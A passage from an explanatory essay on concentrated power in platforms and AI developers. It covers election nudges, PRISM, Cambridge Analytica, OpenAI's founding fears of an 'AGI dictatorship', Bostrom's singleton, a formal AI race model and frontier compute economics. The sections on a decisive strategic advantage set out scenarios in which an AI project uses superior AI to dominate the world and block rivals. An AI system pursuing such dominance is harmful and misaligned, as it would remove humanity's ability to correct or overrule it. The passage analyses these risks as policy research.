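These are good reasons to doubt that a platform could turn a landslide around. They are much less reassuring about a close election. Bond and colleagues point out that George Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. At the effect they measured, the number of Al Gore's supporters who would have needed a reminder to produce that many extra votes is

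537 / 0.0039 ≈ 138,000.

To overcome a margin of one million votes in the same way, a platform would have to remind about 256 million people to vote, more than the US voting-age population in 2010. So a small effect can decide an election when the margin is tiny, as long as it mostly helps one side and nobody offsets it.

Rival sources of information also help less when there are few of them, as in a minor local election. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* tested voting reminders in a simulated Facebook feed. Of the 267 participants, the number who had heard of an upcoming special election rose from 55 to 131. The study did not measure whether anyone voted.

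A fairly small platform might reach 138,000 suitable voters in Florida, but a dominant one would almost certainly have enough of them in whichever state turns out to be close.

### Government access to several companies at once

In June 2013 the press revealed two secret US surveillance programmes, using classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). One of them included PRISM, through which the government obtained messages from internet companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), by an independent US agency, explains the procedure:

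1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of foreign intelligence they want, and a special court reviews the certification and the rules for choosing targets.
2. The government orders a company to assist, and the company must comply unless the court sides with it.
3. The NSA identifies an email address or other account that a foreigner outside the United States uses.
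4. The Federal Bureau of Investigation sends the address to the company, which hands over the messages to and from it until the government cancels the request.

The court does not approve the individual targets. The government counted about 89,000 of them in 2013. As of mid-2011, PRISM supplied 91 percent of the internet communications that the NSA collected under this law, and the rest came from the cables and switches that carry internet traffic. The government kept the companies' names classified, but Politico described them as "popular web businesses", as quoted in E Pluribus Unum's *PCLOB issues report on U.S. government surveillance under Section 702 of FISA*.

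People disagreed about how broad PRISM's surveillance was. An adviser to the EU's highest court wrote that PRISM gave the NSA "unrestricted access to mass data". The Future of Privacy Forum (2015) rejected that description because the agency examined only the messages of people it had targeted. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's description of how PRISM worked supports the Forum's view, though targeting one account can expose the messages of everyone who writes to it.

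The Board judged the surveillance valuable and found no intentional abuse, but it was concerned about how many Americans' messages the agencies collected and searched in the process. Access Now's *PCLOB report fails to consider the rights of non-U.S. persons* objected that the Board had proposed no protection for foreigners, the people the law allowed the agencies to target. PRISM is therefore stronger evidence that a state can easily reach concentrated data than that the data was misused.

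The NSA faced some accountability in secret. In 2011 the special court ruled that part of the agency's handling of data from internet cables was unlawful, and the agency changed its rules and deleted the older data. The public, however, learned about PRISM from a leak.

Concentration mattered more in this episode than in the other three. If one of the companies had closed, its users would probably have moved to another American provider that had to obey the same orders. Because there were only a few large providers, the government could get data on people all over the world by dealing with a handful of legal departments. With thousands of small providers, it would have needed far more orders, and some targets would have used providers outside its reach. Spreading users among countries might only have changed which government had access, since US officials said that European agencies routinely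 made similar demands of their own companies.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that got Facebook data through a personality quiz. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built the quiz as a Facebook app, and about 300,000 people used it. Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends, so the quiz gathered information on up to 87 million people. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), found that Kogan's company matched the Facebook data to existing voter files by name, date of birth and location, and shared profiles of about 30 million US voters with Cambridge Analytica. The profiles included predictions of personality and political leaning, which campaigns could use to decide who saw which advertisement.

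The company's methods were less remarkable than its reputation suggested. The ICO found that it mostly used free, widely available software. Its models were somewhat accurate for the people whose data had trained them, but their accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower". Employees worried that their bosses were exaggerating, and the company does appear to have exaggerated when it advertised 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans.

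The ICO could not establish whether any particular campaign had used specific data from the quiz, and it did not measure how many votes the advertising changed. *Data-Driven Computational Social Network Science*, a review, cites research in which targeting by personality changed what people bought, but none of this evidence shows that it changed the result of an election.

The regulator also found that the company was not involved in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU beyond early enquiries. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that many reports treated this finding as clearing the Leave campaigns of all wrongdoing, when the regulator's letter had answered a limited set of questions.

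Even if the targeting failed, the data was misused, because millions of people had never agreed to give it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. It also took years for anyone to face consequences. The leak first came to light in December 2015, according to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*. In April 2017 the company's director, Alexander Nix, certified to Facebook that it had deleted the data. The FTC began investigating only after the scandal broke in 2018.

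Much of the blame belongs to particular companies. In May 2014 Facebook rejected Kogan's request for longer access to its data but left the app connected under a grace period for existing apps. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook did not generally screen developers before giving them user data, and that its enforcement against rule-breakers often depended on whether it profited from them. Facebook could have prevented this leak by being more careful.

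Concentration explains the size of the Facebook leak, because a quiz on a network with fewer of each user's friends would have exposed fewer people. But Cambridge Analytica also bought hundreds of data points on each of about 160 million Americans from commercial data sellers, and breaking up Facebook would not have affected that supply.

### What regulators changed

The ICO fined Facebook £500,000. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion, then the largest privacy penalty any company had faced. The fine was about a month of Facebook's 2018 revenue, which was $55.8 billion. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and New America's *FTC Announces Historic, Yet Insufficient, Settlement with Facebook for Privacy Violations* (2019) argued that the penalty was too small. Cambridge Analytica had already gone out of business, and Nix was banned for seven years from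 serving as a company director in Britain.

The settlement's 20-year order probably matters more than the fine, because it gives outsiders more insight into Facebook and more ways to punish it. The order requires a privacy committee of independent board members, compliance officers whom Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cannot dismiss, and an outside assessor who gathers evidence instead of relying on management's word. Zuckerberg must also personally certify that the company complies, and a false certification could bring criminal penalties.

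An FTC order may have limited effect. Facebook had been under an FTC privacy order since 2012, and the agency alleged that four months after that order took effect, the company removed a warning about friends' data from its main privacy page. The new terms, as announced, concern privacy and do not restrict voting reminders or experiments on the news feed. They also let Facebook keep WhatsApp, Instagram and its users' data. The order binds only Facebook, so a rival that won over its users would start with none of these duties.

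## 2014 to 2019: The fear of one AI company, and the attempt to answer it with rivals

The data platforms gained their influence gradually, as users joined and stayed. In the mid-2010s, some researchers and technology executives feared that one company might gain power much faster, by building an AI far more capable than people and using it to stop anyone from catching up. They had Google in mind, and they founded OpenAI to compete with it.

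### The singleton and the first project

Much of the vocabulary for this fear came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he used "singleton" for a world order with only one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could overrule.

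A project could reach that position by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's later term for a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. It might make a breakthrough in AI, use its superior technology to stop others from catching up, and then use surveillance to prevent challenges from within. Bostrom thought such an order might be permanent. People would be locked in worldwide, with no rival power to turn to.

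In an ordinary market, a company that arrives six months late can still win customers. But if the leading AI project can use its lead to stop rivals from catching up, second place is worth nothing, and the outcome depends on who comes first and what they want. This argument holds only if the lead grows faster than others can copy the breakthrough. If they can copy it within months, the first project will soon be one of several.

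Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, and that it wouldn't necessarily be bad. A good one could prevent arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot solve together, but a bad one would be very hard to correct. When a single country adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better, but none of this is possible when the system covers the whole world.

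### "Someone other than Google"

DeepMind, an AI laboratory founded in 2010, joined Google in 2014 (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*). In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought humanity would almost certainly develop advanced AI whatever anyone did, and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

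The letter is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages from court records and OpenAI's blog posts. The two sides of the lawsuit chose what to release, so the record is surely incomplete, but it shows what the founders told each other in private.

Altman's first plan was for a nonprofit to own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The plan was meant to counter concentrated power, but it would have left the hardest decisions to five unelected people.

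OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Altman's draft of the announcement said AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Greg Brockman, another founder, gave the reasoning a few months later. If many agents had about the same capabilities, he said, they could keep any one bad actor in check, though he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

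The founders did not plan to share everything. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, argued that if AI suddenly became far more capable, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing all the science would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that "open" meant sharing the benefits.

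Musk wrote in a February 2016 email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The founders' emails contain almost no evidence for the accusation. Nando de Freitas, a former senior DeepMind researcher, called most of their claims about the laboratory "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024). Neither side was neutral, since de Freitas had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI's founders were competing with it for staff.

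### Who would control the rival?

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had learned that competing seriously with Google would take a great deal of money. Sutskever told Musk that universities had been able to keep up when a large computer cluster let a laboratory run more experiments but not bigger ones. Now, he said, researchers could combine hundreds of chips in one experiment, and the smallest competitive cluster was 10 to 100 times larger than before. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, and estimated that one of Google's AI groups had around 100,000.

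The founders therefore discussed a for-profit company and immediately disagreed about who should run it. Musk wanted to "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He said this would change quickly and that he expected about 25 percent of the influence once the board had grown to sixteen members.

Sutskever and Brockman objected in September 2017. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most valuable work.) All of them worried that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create such a dictatorship, so Sutskever and Brockman argued that it would be a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him.

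The founders had first feared one company and one man. Within two years, two of them had the same fear about their own company and a different man. This suggests that the danger came mostly from the leading position itself, and would have remained if a better-intentioned leader had replaced Google.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Shortly before leaving, he endorsed a warning from Andrej Karpathy, who led AI at Tesla, that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google. Karpathy also thought that publishing research might make matters worse, since Google could copy any advance and run it at a scale OpenAI couldn't afford. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%", and said it needed billions of dollars a year.

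### The 2018 Charter

In the Charter it adopted in April 2018, OpenAI promised not to help anyone use AI in ways that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

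The two promises are in tension, because assisting the leader would make a race safer by leaving fewer racers but would also concentrate more power in one project. OpenAI kept some discretion over when to assist, since it would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and work out the terms case by case. Given what the founders had written about DeepMind, it is hard to imagine them helping Google in 2018.

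### A model of the race

Bostrom had helped to analyse the danger of adding competitors two years before OpenAI existed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI:

- There are *n* teams.
- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
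- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When *µ* is large, skill decides the race, because differences in capability are usually bigger than anything a team can gain by dropping precautions. When *µ* is small, dropping precautions can easily change who wins.

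The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*. At the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, the gain equals the cost:

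*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. With five teams, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, each chooses *s* = 2/5, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With two teams, *s* = 1 and there is no risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know more. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, again up to 1. A close race is therefore a dangerous one. For *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

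| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 20.0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own | 18.8% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 22.9% | 45.2% | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in nearly all of the cases the researchers consider. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

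Greater enmity raises the risk wherever teams are cutting corners at all.

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, but the danger does not always grow as they learn more, contrary to the paper's summary. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the risk is 50 percent if they know nothing, 78 percent if each knows only its own capability and 67 percent if they know everything. So when skill matters little and enmity is low, a race can be safer if teams also know their rivals' capability than if each knows only its own.

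### What the model assumes

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. A team that comes second gets no benefit from its own AI, and its precautions make no difference to anyone. If coming second were still profitable, teams would have less reason to take risks with safety. The model also assumes that each additional unit of safety slows a team by the same amount, although precautions sometimes make a product more reliable and easier to sell. Each team chooses its safety level once, with no regulator and no agreement among the teams. The paper has no estimates of *µ* or *e* for real companies, so the percentages only show whether the risk rises or falls.

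The model's most important assumption for comparing one company with several is that only competition makes teams careless, so a team with no rivals would take every precaution. Real monopolists can be overconfident or badly run. In the model, any AI that works is also a success, even if its owner uses it to take over a country. The model therefore covers accidents in a race but leaves out the AGI dictatorship that OpenAI's founders feared.

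The race model and Brockman's argument for rivals can both be right, because they address different dangers. Having several equally capable developers may prevent any one of them from seizing power, but competition may still push them into releasing something unsafe. Researchers returned to this trade-off in 2024 and 2025, when they debated whether one AI project would be safer than several.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and encouraging teams to merge. The Charter's promise to assist a leading rival fits that advice, as does a January 2018 email in which Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In the model's terms, he was arguing for a lower *e*, while Musk's remarks about DeepMind imply an *e* close to 1.

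### OpenAI needs a patron

When Microsoft offered OpenAI cheap computing in 2016, Musk was disgusted by a term that required OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products. Microsoft dropped the term, and either side could end the deal at any time. OpenAI did not keep that freedom for long. In December 2018, Altman was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). OpenAI had come to depend on one technology giant in its effort to challenge another. That dependence has since eased. OpenAI (2026) announced new terms in April,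 describing Microsoft as its "primary cloud partner", no longer its exclusive one.

Disagreements within OpenAI also led to new competitors. Former employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 with a stronger emphasis on safety. Musk launched xAI in 2023.

### The restructuring and the lawsuit

In 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to hand control to a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit with a social purpose. More than 30 people, including Nobel laureates and former employees, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop it. OpenAI then revised the plan to keep the nonprofit in control, with the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, as Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* reports.

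OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, critics of the original plan, lists a mostly independent board and the promise to assist a rival among the safeguards that survived. The nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. The nonprofit also owns shares in the company, which will fund its philanthropy, starting with $25 billion for health and protection against AI risks. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents this as an advantage because the nonprofit will have more to give away if the company succeeds. But the shares also give the nonprofit, which is supposed to restrain OpenAI, a financial reason to want the company to win the race.

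It is now less clear that OpenAI would ever step aside for a rival. The principles it published in April 2026 no longer mention doing so, as Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out. They do oppose the concentration of power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission and profiting from it. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and order up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit. On 18 May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, including a claim against Microsoft. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and Musk said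 he would appeal.

The two attorneys general, with some help from public pressure, preserved the nonprofit's control. A victory for Musk would have changed OpenAI a great deal, but Google, Anthropic and his own xAI would have gone on competing. OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that the company had needed to restructure to keep up in the expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*. In 2015, the founders had cited the same rival as a reason to start a nonprofit.

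### From one feared company to a race among a few

OpenAI achieved part of what its founders wanted, since people who distrust Google can use powerful models from other companies. Competition has been less successful at spreading control beyond a small group of very rich firms. In June 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had filed to sell shares to the public, a week after Anthropic filed at a valuation of $965 billion. SpaceX was due to list that same week.

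The founders' rivalry now extends to distribution. Musk's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, claimed that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone broke antitrust law. It settled with Apple in September 2026 but is still pursuing OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. Musk had helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. His company was now accusing OpenAI of shutting out competitors through a deal with a phone maker, much as the US government had accused Google.

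Adding rivals made the world less dependent on any one developer, but it also gave each developer a reason not to slow down alone. The others would still have that reason if OpenAI were reformed or even closed. Developers would have to slow down together, and the leading ones did not try to arrange this until the second half of 2026.

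## 2020 to 2026: Why leading models come from few firms, and how far others catch up

In 2018 Musk thought OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year to stay relevant, which turned out to be far too low. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry. Few firms can raise that much, which largely explains why so few build the leading models. But developers with much smaller budgets keep matching those models within months.

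### From user data to computing power

A company can train a language model without the records of what people click that a new search engine needs and its established rival mostly holds. The model learns mainly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, and anyone can download a great deal of text from the web. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, mostly on web pages and books, it had no search engine or social network and hardly any customers.

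OpenAI lacked computing power. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, estimates that developers had multiplied the computing power used for leading models by 4.1 every year for 15 years. At that rate, it grows more than a thousandfold in five years. By October 2024, training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Skilled researchers were also scarce, and developers were bidding against each other to hire them.

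User data still has some value. INET notes that developers are running out of good public text, which makes the private text on platforms more valuable. It also notes that chatbots may have a data feedback loop of their own. It's unclear how strong that loop is, but in search, each doubling of data brought only a small gain.

### How many firms the market can pay for

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. The running cost of answering their questions is low by comparison. A firm with many customers therefore spends less per customer on training a similar model than a firm with few.

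Suppose customers pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs each firm $6 billion a year. If *n* equal firms share the market, each gets $30 billion divided by *n*, and it needs at least $6 billion to break even. In symbols,

*n* ≤ *V*/*F*,

where *V* is what the whole market yields above running costs and *F* is each firm's cost of staying at the frontier. Here 30/6 = 5, so the market can support at most five firms. A sixth would leave every firm with $5 billion and a loss. If the cost rises to $15 billion, the market can support only two, and the HHI goes from 2,000 to 5,000 without anyone breaking the law. Reforming one of the two survivors would not make room for a third.

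A growing market can make up for rising costs. If *V* reached $75 billion, five firms could again afford to spend $15 billion each. But firms in this market compete largely by building better models, so they have good reason to spend extra revenue on research. If *F* then grows as fast as *V*, the market won't have room for more firms, however large it gets.

*V* also depends on *n*, because more rivals usually means lower prices. INET reported that competition in 2024 was so fierce that some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. If prices fall all the way to running costs, *V* is zero and no firm can recover its training costs. Only firms with other sources of money, such as Google's search business or patient investors, would then survive. That money can also keep more firms in business than the formula allows, at least for a few years.

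OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of *F*, the fixed cost of keeping up. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving users and doing research and development. If it splits this year's $50 billion the same way, about $25 billion will go to research and development. Four equal firms each spending that much would together need $100 billion a year in revenue above their running costs.

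Little of this goes on the training run that produces the finished model. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in AI regulation, would take about 69 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. It would take less than three days on all the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments, according to Epoch AI, which found the same pattern at other developers. Staying at the frontier is expensive mainly because a firm has to keep testing ideas, many of which presumably fail.

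### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five frontier developers were using in December 2025, expressed as a number of H100 chips:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
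| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The intervals overlap so much that Google DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI. No developer was close to a monopoly, and the largest had about three times as much computing power as the smallest. OpenAI's computing power had grown roughly seventeenfold in two years.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI found that those four and Meta owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share came from chips it designed itself. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that hyperscalers, as companies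 with such large data centres are known, would make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

If OpenAI closed tomorrow, the cloud companies that own most of its chips could rent them to someone else. Its customers would find other models, and the same few companies would still own the data centres. Dependence on the hyperscalers is therefore clearly a problem of few-firm concentration, because the danger would remain after OpenAI was gone.

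Frontier developers probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so a well-funded newcomer could in principle rent enough to compete. That may not last, since the leading developers' share is growing. SpaceX also rents computing power to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI business.

### Landlords who are also investors

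In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars in return for shares or a cut of revenue, along with various rights to consultation, some control or exclusive supply. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer spends $3 billion of it on that company's cloud, the company gains both a stake in the developer and a large customer.

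The staff saw three dangers for competition. Other developers might struggle to get chips and engineers, the partners might find it too costly to switch clouds, and the cloud companies might learn technical and business secrets from firms they compete with. The staff described how these harms could arise but did not find that they had.

Since then, developers have gained more choice of supplier. Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Anthropic rents from several companies and was planning to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A developer with several suppliers can bargain with each of them. But most of these suppliers belong to the same small group, which earns money whichever developer wins. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that this makes Amazon, Microsoft and Google the most likely long-term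 winners, because "bigger is better" in AI means more demand for their data centres.

A former FTC litigator warns in the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* that hyperscalers are taking controlling stakes in AI companies so that the industry develops in a way that suits their infrastructure. "Controlling" is too strong for OpenAI, whose nonprofit appoints the directors. But the incentive is real, because a hyperscaler that owns a stake in its customer has little reason to fund research into models that need fewer chips.

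The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, takes the opposite view. It argues that firms innovate in order to reshape their markets, so the number of firms today is a poor guide to how much progress to expect. That is a fair reply to the claim that concentration must slow AI down, and progress at the frontier has not been slow. But fast progress could still leave control with the same firms.

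### Can a leader's AI widen its lead?

INET describes an "intelligence feedback loop" that could help a leading developer more than user data helped Google. A firm with better AI uses it to speed up research, so it develops a better model sooner, and that model speeds up research again. A rival that starts slightly behind might never catch up.

The best evidence that such a loop has started comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain this. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to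 AI assistance, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

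Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a less certain estimate than its headline suggests. METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using a single score that combines many benchmarks. Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other firms' models. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, unlike much research work.

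Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason for a firm competing with those developers, and it implies that Anthropic thinks its lead depends partly on secrets.

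Even a true doubling would not prove that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, because METR compared the company with its own past. Its rivals also have capable AI, and if it speeds up their research just as much, the order of the firms stays the same.

A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in capability grows. Suppose the follower is four months behind and both firms improve by 2 points a month on some scale. The gap is 8 points. If both firms come to improve twice as fast and the delay stays at four months, the gap grows to 16 points. The delay is what matters to someone who wants a good model at a fair price, but the gap in points would matter more if a leader wanted to use its advantage against others.

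The delay can grow only if the leader has something its rivals can't obtain soon, such as an unreleased model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes charts in which Anthropic revealed three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its own unreleased November model. At least two firms therefore have private models, which is evidence against one firm pulling far ahead of all the others. It also means that everyone outside those firms is further behind than released products would suggest.

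### How quickly others catch up

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's best released model on mathematics and programming. DeepSeek said that training the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, not the research before it, so comparing it with a rival's whole budget is misleading. Still, a company without an American hyperscaler behind it had nearly reached the frontier. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, but the hyperscalers went on to spend more than ever.

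*The Epoch Brief* estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, so DeepSeek's success was not a one-off. The average gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index was 8 points, comparable to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A business that is content with last summer's best model can therefore choose an open-weight one, run it on any cloud, and keep it if the developer changes its terms, which leaves the business with little lock-in at the model layer.

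Competition among closed models has also benefited customers. INET counted 14 companies whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4 by October 2024, about a year and a half after its release. Over the same period, OpenAI cut the cost of generating output by 92 percent and made its models more than three times as fast.

The leader in sales has changed too. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of the market for models used by businesses fell from 50 percent in late 2023 to 25 percent in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 32 percent. Google, by contrast, led search for about two decades. The shift is good evidence against lock-in to a single firm, but much weaker evidence against concentration in a few firms, because the customers who left one frontier developer mostly went to another.

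Followers benefit from algorithmic progress, which means methods that get the same capability from less computing. An older study by Ho and co-authors found that the computing needed to reach a given level fell by about 3 times a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025, counted improvements made after the main training phase as well, and got 16 to 60 times a year. The difference matters a great deal to a latecomer. Here is what it would cost to match a $140 million training run one year later:

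| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost of matching the run a year later |
|---|---|
| 3 times | $47 million |
| 16 times | $9 million |
| 60 times | $2 million |

At the fastest rate, the cost would fall below $40,000 after two years, which is a good reason not to extrapolate that rate very far. Part of the saving also comes from copying what the leader has already worked out, which lowers the cost of following but not of being first.

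### Training runs below 10²⁶ operations

Figures that Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 complicate the view that progress depends on ever-larger training runs. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, but still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

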